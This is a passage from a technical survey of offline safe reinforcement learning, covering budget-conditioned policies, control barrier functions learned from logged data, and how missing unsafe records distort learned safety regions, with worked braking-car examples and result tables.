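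This uses every logged transition and gives one policy for all budgets, but it leaves little training for any one budget. If each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the maximum budget is 100. At deployment, BCRL converts the remaining limit and the number of steps left into a discounted budget. For a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps, the discounted budget starts at about 2, and at most 2 percent of the sampled budgets are that low.

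The conversion also replaces the update in the theorem, so the proof does not cover the deployed controller. The controller doesn't check Q_c* before acting and relies instead on the policy having learned to imitate only allowed actions. Once the accumulated cost exceeds the budget, the remaining budget is negative, which never happens in training.

### Results in the grid world and on DSRL

In a small grid world with known dynamics, the paper compared the method with the exact optimum from a linear program. When movement was random, the method met the cost limit and earned slightly less reward than the optimum. The gap closed as movement became more predictable.

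The paper tested BCRL on all 38 DSRL tasks at three cost limits each, from 20 to 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and from 10 to 40 elsewhere. CAPS, one of the comparison methods, learns several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium return, cost | Bullet return, cost | MetaDrive return, cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 | 0 |
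| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 | 4 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 17 |
| LSPC | 0.34, 1.10 | 0.60, 1.01 | 0.74, 1.24 | 18 |

BCRL was the only method to meet the limit on every task, and it trained in minutes instead of hours. But these limits are much looser than those used for FISOR and EpiFlow, and a policy can meet them with dozens of violations per episode.

The table shows results from the version for random outcomes in the first two simulators and from the deterministic version in MetaDrive. Both versions met the limits on all 38 tasks, but the deterministic version earned a higher return in MetaDrive (0.69 versus 0.48).

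The result depends on the expectile used to learn the cost values, which the paper sets to 0.2 for Bullet and 0.3 for Safety-Gymnasium. On BallRun, the normalized cost was 0.07 with an expectile of 0.2 but 3.09 with 0.3. On Hopper, it was 1.19 with 0.2 but 0.80 with 0.3. A designer who has only logged data cannot run the policies to discover this. Training the cost values too little can also raise the cost. When their training stopped after 20 percent of the usual steps, the cost on CarCircle1 rose from 0.50 to 2.79, although four other tasks changed much less.

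### Steering ships through the Singapore Strait

The same paper applied BCRL to about 125,000 voyages of tankers and cargo ships, recorded over two years. The simulated tests used the most congested fifth of the scenarios. In each test, the policy steered one ship while the others repeated their recorded paths. The policy received a reward of 100 if its ship reached its destination, and a cost of 1 for every ten-second step that brought the ship within 555 m of another. CCAC, another comparison method, uses a generative model that takes the budget as an input.

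| Controller | Steps within 555 m of another ship | Average distance from the recorded path | Reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 0 m | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 52 m | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 87 m | 73% |
| LSPC | 17% | 252 m | 23% |
| CCAC | 11% | 371 m | 0% |

Of the learned policies, BCRL best balanced avoiding close encounters with staying on the route. The others avoided more close encounters, but mainly by straying from the route. BCRL's improvement over the captains is small, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and it missed the destination in 12 percent of runs. The test also leaves out how other ships would react. Another ship's captain might give way, or might turn the same way and make the encounter worse.

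### How Sauté handles the same budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had already used the deterministic budget update in *Sauté RL* for agents that learn by interaction. They trace the idea to Daryin and Kurzhanski (2005). Once the remaining budget falls below zero, Sauté replaces the task cost with a large penalty n at every step. An ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the extended problem, so Sauté works as a wrapper around the simulator. Starting episodes with random budgets trains a policy for a range of limits.

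Sauté is designed to keep the cost of *every* episode within the budget, even when outcomes are random. In the earlier example with a budget of 1, Sauté would penalize the action because it has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a cost of 10, while BCRL allows it because the average cost is 1. Sootla and colleagues prove that the solution's value converges to that of the strict problem as n grows. With a finite n, a policy may still have a small chance of exceeding the budget if the reward is high enough.

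BCRL calculates beforehand whether the budget can last, whereas a Sauté agent has to learn this from penalties it receives after the budget runs out. *Beyond Hard Constraints* describes Sauté as needing live episodes to track the budget. But the budget update uses only the recorded cost, so an offline learner could apply it to logged transitions with made-up budgets, much as BCRL does. The learner would still have to learn from the log which states make exceeding the budget unavoidable.

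### What the extra number costs

The extra number adds a dimension to the state, so the networks have to learn a more complicated function from the same transitions. Made-up targets and budgets add no information about the dynamics, so if the log contains no safe detour, no choice of z or δ will reveal one. In EpiFlow, when z is near the top of its sampled range, dividing by γ can push z′ beyond the largest sampled target, where V̂ is an extrapolation.

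Randomness is a more serious problem for the epigraph method than for BCRL. If the same action can lead to different rewards and violations, there is no longer a yes-or-no answer to whether a policy can earn z safely. Because the average of a maximum also differs from the maximum of the averages, So and Fan had to define their value carefully even for the random actions their agent takes while exploring. EpiFlow assumes deterministic dynamics, and a robust version would need the worst possible next states, which cannot be identified from a log.

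## Learning barrier functions from demonstrations and logs

Most of the methods so far train a new policy. But a designer may already have a controller, such as a policy cloned from the log, and only want to keep the system inside the feasible region. The usual tool for this is a *control barrier function*, a function B that is at least zero on a chosen safe set and negative outside it, together with a limit on how fast B may fall. At runtime, a safety filter corrects any action from the controller that would break this limit.

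### How fast the margin may shrink

Control theory writes x for the state and u for the action, and it usually works in continuous time. Most barrier methods assume *control-affine* dynamics, which means that the action enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x) · u.

Here ẋ is the state's rate of change, f(x) is the part that does not depend on the action, and g(x) is the effect of the action. A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there. To make the set B ≥ 0 forward invariant, the controller must always choose an action that satisfies

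L_f B(x) + L_g B(x) · u + κ(B(x)) ≥ 0.

L_f B and L_g B are the gradient of B multiplied by f and g, so the first two terms add up to Ḃ, the rate at which B changes. The function κ increases with B, and κ(0) = 0. A common choice is κ(B) = αB with a positive constant α. The condition then becomes Ḃ ≥ −αB, which keeps B at or above B(0) · e^(−αt), so B stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. B is a valid control barrier function if every state in the set has an available action that meets the condition.

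The condition lets B fall quickly far inside the set but not at all at the boundary, where B is zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues introduced this form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) because earlier conditions required Ḃ ≥ 0 everywhere, which stops the system from ever moving closer to the boundary. They also showed that, under mild assumptions, every forward invariant set satisfies the relaxed condition. Outside the set, B is negative, so the condition forces it to rise, which moves the system back toward the set after a disturbance pushes it out.

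### The filter for the braking car

The filter takes a proposed action u_ref and solves

minimize ‖u − u_ref‖² over the available actions u, subject to the barrier condition.

If u_ref meets the condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter picks the action closest to u_ref that meets the condition. Finding this action is a *quadratic program*, because the objective is quadratic in u and the condition is linear in u once the state is known. Computers solve such programs very quickly.

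For the braking car, let u be the deceleration, between 0 and 2 m/s², and let B = d − v²/4, the distance left over after full braking. The distance d shrinks at rate v and the speed v at rate u, so L_f B = −v and L_g B = v/2. The condition becomes

−v + (v/2) · u + αB ≥ 0, or u ≥ 2 − 2αB/v.

The solution is therefore to brake at whichever is larger, u_ref or 2 − 2αB/v. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s:

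| Distance to the wall | B | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 10 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 | 1 m/s² |
| 26 m | 1 | 1.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | −5 | 3 m/s², which the car cannot do |

A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier. At 30 m, the minimum is 1.5 m/s² for α = 0.5 and zero for α = 2. Ames and colleagues applied the same idea to adaptive cruise control, where a car holds a chosen speed but must keep its distance from the car ahead. Their program treats the distance rule as a hard constraint and relaxes the speed target when the two conflict.

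### Why the safety value is a barrier function

The car's B is its safety value V_h with the sign reversed, and this construction works in general. In a feasible state, the safest action keeps V_h from rising. So with B = −V_h, some action gives Ḃ ≥ 0, which satisfies the barrier condition for any κ. The resulting safe set is the whole feasible region, which is the largest safe set any barrier function can have. *V-OCBF* credits Choi and colleagues with combining safety values and barrier functions in 2021 as the *control barrier-value function*.

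The filter needs the slope of B, which may not exist everywhere. For example, V_h has a ridge where an obstacle lies straight ahead and swerving left is as good as swerving right. Methods that check Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0, such as FISOR, need neither the slope nor the dynamics, but they have to generate candidate actions and test them one by one, whereas a quadratic program finds the closest acceptable action directly.

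### When no available action satisfies the condition

With B = d − v²/4, the car's program has a solution wherever B ≥ 0. A barrier function that ignores the actuator limits does not guarantee this. Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the car can brake at 4 m/s² and uses B = d − v²/8. At 20 m and 10 m/s, B is 7.5 and the filter accepts braking at 1 m/s², even though a crash is already unavoidable. The program becomes infeasible only later, when the condition requires more than 2 m/s². The plain distance B = d is worse. Braking affects position only through speed, so L_g B is zero and u drops out of the condition.

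Outside the safe set, the optimization program can have no solution, even with a well-designed barrier. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) gives the example ẋ = u, B = x, with actions between −1 and 1. The barrier condition is u ≥ −x, so when x is below −1, the system would have to move back toward the safe set faster than its maximum speed of 1.

Barriers can also conflict with each other. If a truck follows the car closely, the barrier for the wall may require braking at 1.5 m/s² or more while the barrier for the truck requires braking at 1 m/s² or less. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) shows that, for the controller it analyzes, the program can lack a solution only where at least two barriers are zero at once. That program has a solution throughout the combined safe set if some controller can keep the system in that set.

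*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) offers one remedy, a added constraint that keeps the system in states where some control input satisfies both the barrier condition and the control limits. This constraint may also conflict with the limits and require another, so the paper looks for constraints that are compatible from the start. *Soft-Minimum Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control Subject to Actuation Constraints* (2023) measures how close the optimization problem is to having no solution and gradually hands over to a backup controller as it gets closer.

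V-OCBF, which learns its barrier from a log, adds a slack variable δ to the left side of the condition and a penalty λδ² to the objective, so the program always has a solution. However, a quadratic penalty relaxes the condition slightly whenever the filter intervenes, even if an exact solution exists. At 25 m and 10 m/s, the car must brake at 2 m/s². If the controller proposes coasting and λ = 1, the relaxed program returns 1.92 m/s². With λ = 100, the result is within 0.001 m/s² of the required braking. *V-OCBF* reports that δ stayed close to zero in its experiments.

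### Covering safe demonstrations with small balls

The remaining problem is to find B. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn it from trajectories on which an expert never broke the rule, assuming that the dynamics f and g are known exactly.

They put a ball of radius ε around every expert state and call the union of these balls D. Around D they add a thin ring, sample states from it and treat them as unsafe, although nobody has observed a violation there. They then look for a smooth function B that meets three requirements:

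- B ≥ γ_safe at expert states, except those close to the ring.
- B ≤ −γ_unsafe at the sampled ring states.
- L_f B + L_g B · u + κ(B) ≥ γ_dyn at expert states, where u is the expert's own action.

These requirements cover only finitely many states, so the proof needs a bound on how much the functions can change between them. A function with *Lipschitz bound* L changes by at most L per unit of distance. If B has this bound and every state in the ring lies within ε̄ of a sample, B is at most −γ_unsafe + L · ε̄ there, which is negative as long as ε̄ < γ_unsafe/L. Similarly, every state in D lies within ε of an expert state, so the left side of the barrier condition is at least γ_dyn − L_q · ε, where L_q is the Lipschitz bound for that expression. If all these inequalities hold, B is a valid barrier function on D, and its safe set lies inside D.

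Robey and colleagues checked the inequalities in full on a system with two state variables, using ε = 0.0167, ε̄ = 0.0333, γ_unsafe = 0.3 and γ_dyn = 0.01. With these values, B could change by up to 9 per unit of distance near the ring samples, but the barrier condition could change by only 0.6 per unit near the expert states. The margins also conflict, because B has to drop from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the demonstrations and the ring without becoming too steep. The expert states close to the ring are therefore exempt from the first requirement.

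The exemption shrinks the certified set. In the test, the rule required only that both coordinates stay at or below 1, and the expert moved around the origin. The certified set was a band between radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. The hole inside the band was also safe, but the expert had not gone there, so the method treated the hole's edge as unsafe. Robey and colleagues point out that the hole needs no artificial unsafe samples if every path from it to an unsafe state has to cross the certified band.

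### What known dynamics contribute

The method uses the dynamics to compute the value of the barrier condition at each expert state, to bound how that value changes between states, and to run the filter. A log could replace the dynamics in the first of these uses, since the rate of change of B over a recorded transition approximates Ḃ. It cannot provide the bound, because the dynamics might change abruptly between recorded transitions. For example, the log would not show a patch of ice between two recorded positions.

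The number of samples needed is another obstacle. Covering a region of diameter r takes on the order of (r/ε)^n balls for n state variables. With r/ε = 60, that is 3,600 balls for two variables and about 47 billion for six. Demonstrations help because only the part of the state space that experts use has to be covered. Robey and colleagues also learned a barrier for two aircraft with six state variables, partly from people who steered the aircraft in a web-based simulator. However, they fully checked the conditions only for the two-variable system.

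The check is even harder for deep networks. The certified example used a weighted sum of 200 fixed wave-shaped functions, whose Lipschitz bounds follow from a formula. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, though good upper bounds exist. The barrier condition also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the network's gradient, and in 2020 Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for estimating it except sampling after training.

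*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the assumption of exact dynamics. It allows errors in the dynamics model and in the state estimate, provided that known functions bound both. The barrier condition must then hold for every system and every state consistent with the bounds. For the car whose brakes may deliver as little as 1.6 m/s², the barrier would be d − v²/3.2 instead of d − v²/4. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with camera images as input. The guarantee depends on the error bounds being correct, and a log alone does not supply them.

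### Treating unusual actions as dangerous

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, also learn from safe demonstrations only, but without known dynamics and directly from images. They train an encoder that compresses each image into a short state vector, along with a control-affine model of how that vector changes. To obtain unsafe examples, they proceed as follows:

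1. Train a cloned policy that gives a probability density for each action in each state.
2. Draw random actions in a logged state and keep those to which the cloned policy assigns a low density.
3. Use the learned model to predict where each of these actions leads one step later, and label that state unsafe.

The rest resembles the method of Robey and colleagues, but with penalties instead of strict requirements. B should be positive at logged states and negative at the artificial ones, and the logged actions should satisfy the barrier condition.

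Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot in a room with an obstacle and on a simulated car in a corridor with four corners, and compared it with two simpler filters. One rejects actions that are unlikely under the cloned policy, and the other rejects actions on which several learned models disagree. The controllers being filtered did not account for safety; the robot's headed straight for its goal and the car's drove forward. The table gives the share of time spent in violation, with the best threshold for each simpler filter. Intervention is the total squared change to the actions.

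| Filter | Robot: violation | Robot: intervention | Car: violation | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Unlikely actions | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Model disagreement | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier was safer than rejecting unlikely actions and changed the controller less, probably because it accounts for where an action leads as well as how unusual it is. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler filters, though, because they test 200 random actions and, if none passes, execute the original one. A stricter fallback, such as stopping, might have narrowed the gap.

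These labels mark the edge of the data, which may not be the edge of the feasible region. They are least reliable for emergency maneuvers. If the logged drivers rarely braked hard, the cloned policy gives full braking a low density, and the method labels the resulting state unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues also require demonstrations that contain no state from which failure is unavoidable.

### Learning from safe and unsafe trajectories

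Many logs contain violations, which give the learner real unsafe examples. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train a network B to be positive at states labeled safe and negative at states labeled unsafe. They also train it so that transitions into safe states satisfy the barrier condition and transitions into unsafe states fail it. A further penalty keeps B from changing too much in one step.

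Their main addition comes from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the values of actions missing from the log. At each safe logged state, they draw random actions, predict the next states with a learned model and add a penalty that approximates the highest B among them:

τ · log Σ exp(B(x′)/τ).

Here τ is a temperature, unrelated to expectiles. The penalty pushes B down hardest at the predicted state where B is highest. If three predicted states have B values of 2, 1 and −1 and τ = 1, they receive about 71, 26 and 4 percent of the push. The sum also includes the logged next state, but the other penalties hold B up there, so B falls mainly at states the log does not cover.

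In a navigation task with two-dimensional positions, the conservative barrier and a plain one without the extra penalty both prevented every collision. When the input was an image, averaged over three controllers, runs with the conservative barrier had fewer collisions than runs with the plain one (1.3 versus 14 percent) and reached the goal more often (79 versus 60 percent).

On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, Tabbara and Sibai put the filters around five policies trained offline. These are the average normalized costs:

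| Task | No filter | Plain barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.10 |
| Hopper | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |

A badly learned filter can evidently make a controller much less safe. In the two-dimensional task, one controller hit the obstacle in every run with the in-distribution barrier. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the logged trajectories in this task lay close together, so an unusual action from one trajectory often led to a state that another had visited safely, and the same states were labelled both safe and unsafe.

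The conservative barrier did not make every policy safe. One still had a normalized cost of 1.40 on Swimmer and 1.16 on Hopper. The best combination on Swimmer paired the barrier with a policy cloned only from safe trajectories, and had a cost of 0.03 and a return of 0.45. But that policy already had a cost of 0.12 and a return of 0.43 without any barrier. FISOR had a cost of 0.01 but a return of −0.08.

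A weakness of this training scheme is that it labels states only by whether they break the rule now. A car 20 m from the wall at 10 m/s has not crashed, so it would count as safe, and the loss would push B above zero there. The published tests mostly avoid this problem. In the navigation tasks, the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, and the training leaves out states close to the obstacle.

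### Leaving the moments before a crash unlabeled

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) label only the collision itself as unsafe when a trajectory ends in one, and leave the nine steps before it unlabeled. During training, a second network, the actor, proposes the safest action similar to those in the data for each unlabeled state. The method labels the state safe if that action leads to a state where the barrier function B is positive and that resembles the training data, and unsafe otherwise. It judges resemblance with two classifiers that have different thresholds, and rejects any state on which they disagree.

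The actor also changes how the method applies the barrier condition. A valid barrier needs only one suitable action per state, but the methods above require every logged safe action to satisfy the condition. Castañeda and colleagues do this deliberately, to keep the filter from excluding actions that the log shows to be acceptable. This requirement causes problems when drivers behave differently. A driver at 30 m and 10 m/s may safely coast for a moment before braking fully, but coasting lowers B by 10 per second, and with α = 1 the condition allows only 5. Training would distort B to make the coasting satisfy the condition. Yu and colleagues enforce the condition only for the actor's action. In simulation, their method handled data from many different controllers, while the standard training did poorly.

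They also tested it on a real wheeled robot moving among pedestrians at up to 0.22 m/s. The training data were 40 minutes of manual driving, of which 25 were failures. Over 30 runs, the success rates were:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Barrier with unlabeled data | 93.3% |
| Standard learned barrier | 46.7% |
| Standard navigation software, two versions | 80.0% and 86.7% |
| Repulsion from obstacles | 80.0% |

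The method succeeded in 28 runs and the standard barrier in 14, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It succeeded in only two more runs than the better navigation software. All of its failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways that did not appear in the data.

The method uses known dynamics for the robot but not for the pedestrians. Its runtime filter samples actions instead of solving a quadratic program, so the dynamics need not be control-affine. If no sampled action passes, the filter returns an error, and the designer decides how the system should respond.

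### V-OCBF, a barrier from a value recursion

The methods above classify states and then enforce the barrier condition with penalties. V-OCBF instead learns the safety value from the log, much as FISOR does, with the discounted recursion and an expectile loss. It reverses the signs and uses the result as the barrier, so the car at 20 m gets a negative B once the log includes what happens next. Training the barrier requires no dynamics model, but the filter needs one to compute L_f B and L_g B, so a separate network learns f and g from the same log.

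In the main test, a Dubins car must avoid a circular obstacle. The log came from 1,500 runs with random steering. A cloned policy proposed actions, and each barrier filtered them using the same learned dynamics model. The last column shows the share of starting states from which the controller stayed safe.

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning without a filter | 48.92% | 20.5 | 42.5% |
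| Cloning with a barrier trained as by Robey and colleagues | 92.48% | 44.6 | 81.9% |
| Cloning with the in-distribution barrier | 92.87% | 48.2 | 83.3% |
| Cloning with the conservative barrier | 93.56% | 49.7 | 90.9% |
| FISOR | 95.78% | 52.3 | 90.1% |
| Cloning with V-OCBF | 98.28% | 54.9 | 92.6% |

From about 5 percent of all states, the car cannot turn tightly enough to avoid a crash, so no method could score much above 95 percent in the last column, and V-OCBF comes close to that limit.

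Most of the improvement over cloning comes from simply having a filter, and the value recursion adds a few more percentage points. With τ = 0.5, which averages over the logged behavior instead of favoring its best outcomes, V-OCBF kept 96.53 percent of episodes safe, more than FISOR did. Raising τ to 0.99 increased this to 98.28 percent.

On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits, however, V-OCBF had no cost at τ = 0.9 but a small cost and lower reward at 0.99. V-OCBF applies the expectile directly to the outcomes, so a lucky outcome looks like a good action. *V-OCBF* gives the same reason for avoiding very high τ when the dynamics are random. FISOR's separate Q_h network can average over the outcomes of each action before the expectile picks the best action.

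A second navigation test involved a boat in a river whose current can be stronger than the boat's engine. V-OCBF kept 97.56 percent of episodes safe, compared with 88.43 percent for a barrier trained with Robey and colleagues' method and 85.78 percent for FISOR.

### Learned against true dynamics

Because the equations of the Dubins car are known, the experiment could show how much the learned dynamics model costs:

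| Barrier training | Dynamics in the filter | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From logged transitions | true | 99.52% | 55.9 |
| From logged transitions | learned | 98.28% | 54.9 |
| Through the learned model | learned | 94.64% | 46.4 |

Training the barrier through the learned model does the most damage, because the training relies on the model's predictions for actions missing from the log. Using the learned model in the filter more than triples the share of unsafe episodes, from 0.48 to 1.72 percent, which matters under a hard constraint. When the dynamics network received only a quarter of its usual training, its prediction error tripled and 3.68 percent of episodes were unsafe.

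In a further test, random noise of up to 20 percent of the control range barely changed V-OCBF's results. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness to errors in the dynamics. But zero-mean noise largely cancels out over many steps, so the test is weaker evidence of robustness to consistent errors, such as always overestimating how well the brakes work.

### Which guarantees survive approximation

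The exact guarantee requires a valid barrier, correct dynamics, an optimization program that always has a solution, and a controller whose output varies continuously with the state. Robey and colleagues give a certificate that keeps the guarantee for a learned function if the dynamics are known and the samples are dense enough. Lindemann and colleagues extend this result to bounded errors. Castañeda and colleagues, Tabbara and Sibai, and *V-OCBF* all state that their trained networks carry no formal guarantee. Their losses check the conditions only at training samples, with no bound on the error between them.

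A valid barrier tolerates some error in the dynamics. If the filter's estimate of Ḃ is never off by more than e, the true rate satisfies Ḃ ≥ −αB − e, and B cannot fall below −e/α. For the car, an error of 0.5 m/s with α = 1 would let B fall at most half a meter below zero. This bound holds only if the program still has a solution when B is slightly negative. With B = d − v²/4 it has none, because even full braking only keeps B constant. A barrier designed for brakes of 1.8 m/s² leaves some braking in reserve. At 10 m/s, full braking then raises B by 1.1 m/s, which is enough to offset the error, but the filter keeps 27.8 m of stopping distance instead of 25 m.

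Time steps break the guarantee too. With α = 2, the filter lets the car coast at 30 m and 10 m/s, since it could start braking a moment later. If the controller acts only once per second, the car will be at 20 m before the next decision, and a crash is unavoidable. A version for discrete time avoids this by limiting the loss over a whole step:

B(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − αΔt) · B(x_k).

With one-second steps and α = 0.5, the car would have to brake at about 1.5 m/s².

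Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, use this discrete condition for a robot arm with seven joints. They trained the barrier on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles, then used it to correct the same planner. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6 percent of plans reached the target without a collision, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 versions of a collision classifier. With obstacles of random size and position, the rate fell to 33.0 percent. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to the barrier's corrections, which take the arm into states that the uncorrected planner never visited and that were therefore missing from the barrier's training data.

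## When the logged data never reaches the safety boundary

All the methods described so far have to locate the edge of the feasible region from logged transitions, whether they learn a safety value, a series of classifiers or a barrier function. If no logged transitions are near that edge, better training cannot fix the problem, because the data lack the information needed to locate it.

### Two rules that fit the same log

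Suppose drivers have approached the wall thousands of times and always stopped at least 10 m away. The log contains distance, speed, braking and a yes-or-no cost, and every cost is zero. The costs would all be zero whether the rule forbade only hitting the wall or also forbade coming within 9 m of it, perhaps because people walk there.

The two rules have different feasible regions. The car needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it must start braking at least 25 m from the wall under the first rule and 34 m under the second. From 30 m, full braking stops it 5 m from the wall. This is safe under the first rule, but under the second the car enters the forbidden zone at 4 m/s.

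A learning algorithm computes a region from the log, so the same log gives the same region whichever rule is true (or the same distribution over regions, if training is random). Whether that region includes or excludes the state at 30 m, it is wrong under one of the two rules. A larger network or longer training does not fix this, and neither would a million more approaches of the same kind, because they also have zero cost under both rules.

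A zone starting anywhere between 0 and 10 m would fit the data equally well. To be safe in all these cases, a learner would have to require 35 m at 10 m/s, treating the edge of the data as the safety boundary. Castañeda and colleagues do roughly this with their in-distribution barrier. If only the wall is dangerous, the car loses 10 m of usable road.

A designer who knows the rule can compute a graded h, such as −d, which determines where the zone starts. But the log still has no records of the last 10 m. The exact V_h is −10 or lower in every state of these approaches, so the network has to extrapolate to reach zero. Linear extrapolation happens to be correct for this car, but it would be wrong if there were ice next to the wall.

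### What training does with a log of zeros

With FISOR's labels, h is −1 in every record. If V_h is also −1, the training target is

0.01 · (−1) + 0.99 · max{−1, −1} = −1,

so V_h = Q_h = −1 makes both losses exactly zero. Because the discounted update is a contraction, no other exact solution exists on a log that contains every next state. Away from the logged states, no loss applies. A network that outputs −1 on all its training data will usually output something close to −1 elsewhere, including for a car 5 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

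The rest of FISOR then has no safety information. Every action has a Q_h below zero, so every training weight is exp(3 · A_r), and the policy imitates the actions that earned the most reward. At deployment, FISOR still executes whichever of 16 candidate actions has the lowest Q_h, but their Q_h values now differ only because of the network's fitting errors.

Other methods fail in the same way. MoViL labels every transition 1, so no layer removes a state. A barrier function B trained without unsafe examples can equal 1 everywhere. Its slope is then zero, so the barrier condition reduces to α ≥ 0, which every action satisfies.

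Learning a model of the environment does not help by itself. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on camera images to predict the next state, reward and cost, then trains a policy partly on trajectories the model generates. If the log contains no violations, the cost predictor can fit the data perfectly by predicting zero for every image. The policy could then crash in the model without incurring any predicted cost.

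### When the rescue actions are missing

The log from the timid drivers, who never braked harder than 1 m/s², has a different gap. Even if it contains crashes, the learned region requires 50 m at 10 m/s instead of 25 m. The log again lacks the information to correct this, because these drivers would have produced the same log in a car whose brakes cannot exceed 1 m/s², and that car does need 50 m. MoViL's recovery theorem assumes the log has no such gap.

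Missing violations therefore make the learned region too large, and missing rescue actions make it too small:

| What the log contains | Distance the learned region requires at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| Crashes and full braking | 25 m |
| Crashes, but no braking above 1 m/s² | 50 m |
| Full braking, but no violations | none |
| No violations and no braking above 1 m/s² | none |

When both are missing, the learned region includes the start at 30 m, but the policy has only gentle braking to imitate. The errors do not cancel, because even if the policy brakes as hard as any logged driver, the vehicle hits the wall at 6.3 m/s.

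### Logs with partial gaps

Many logs contain some violations, but too few. When outcomes are random, the safety estimate depends on the share of violations among similar records. Suppose a way of overtaking causes a collision at the next step 20 percent of the time. With its usual settings, FISOR counts an action as safe if this rate is below about 3.9 percent. Deleting nine out of ten collision records would lower the rate in the log to 2.4 percent, and FISOR would count the maneuver as safe. Deleting nine out of ten records regardless of outcome would leave the rate at 20 percent.

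A log may also contain only one kind of violation. If it has many crashes into walls and no collisions with cyclists, V_h varies as it should near walls but stays at −1 near cyclists. Summary statistics for the whole log will still look normal.

Recordings often stop just before harm occurs. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes robot data in which someone halts the recording whenever a collision is imminent. The last recorded state satisfies the rule, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A log cut off with the car at 20 m and 10 m/s would also show no violation, although a crash was already unavoidable. Wang and Zhang do not count a time limit as a violation. This is correct for ordinary time limits, but if the log does not distinguish them from emergency stops, the dangerous state looks safe.

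An intervention can also make the log misleading. Suppose the controller chooses to coast but a safety driver brakes fully, and the log pairs the controller's choice with the car's actual motion. The log then appears to show that coasting stops the car, so Q_h for coasting gets the value of full braking.

Finally, the recorded features may not show that a step was unsafe. In one walking-robot task with a speed limit, the observation gives the speed at the end of each step, but the cost depends on the speed during the step. The paper on proactive cost generation tested simple rules for this task on 100 unsafe records. A rule that flagged every speed above 95 percent of the limit missed two of them, and a 90 percent threshold missed one.

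### How reward draws the policy into the gap

An error in V_h matters only in states the policy visits, but reward can draw the policy toward unsafe states, because safety rules usually forbid something that would earn reward, such as driving fast or taking a shortcut past a hazard. Careful drivers give up some of that reward because they know the danger. The log doesn't record their reasons, so if V_h misses the danger, training will favor riskier driving than theirs.

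A policy can leave the data even if each of its actions looks ordinary. Suppose the drivers start 65 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brake at 1 m/s² on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 from step to step. They stop about 15 m from the wall. If the reward advantage falls by 0.5 for each extra m/s² of braking, FISOR's weights lower the average braking by

3 · 0.5 · 0.3² = 0.135 m/s².

The new average of 0.865 m/s² is less than half a standard deviation from the old one. But if the car keeps braking at this rate, it needs 57.8 m to stop instead of 50 m. It then stops about 7 m from the wall, which violates the 9 m rule, and the log has no records that close to the wall.

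Staying close to the logged actions is therefore not enough. The coverage condition in FISOR's safety proof requires the policy to visit each state at most C times as often as the log does, for some constant C, so the policy can't visit states that are absent from the log. Zheng and colleagues describe enforcing this condition as a longstanding challenge for offline learning.

The drift appears in a test on AntCircle, where a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a circle but must not cross a boundary on either side. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* trained FISOR on this task without unsafe records. The learned V_h did not separate feasible from infeasible states, and the policy took the robot beyond the logged positions and violated the constraint many times. Zheng and colleagues had reported a cost of 0.00 on AntCircle when the log included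 unsafe records.

A safety filter has the same problem, because the controller it filters determines which of its errors matter. Tabbara and Sibai tested this in their image-based navigation task. With the in-distribution barrier, whose only unsafe training examples are artificial, a controller that steered straight for the goal collided in 80 percent of runs, while two controllers cloned from the log collided in 14 and 10 percent. The conservative barrier, trained on real unsafe examples, depended much less on the controller, with collisions in at most 4 percent of runs.

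### Experiments with unsafe records removed

Few experiments vary the amount of unsafe data directly. The largest is in the paper on proactive cost generation, which removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. The costs are relative to a limit of 10 per episode, and the results are averages over three training seeds with 20 test episodes per task:

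| Method | Normalized return | Normalized cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
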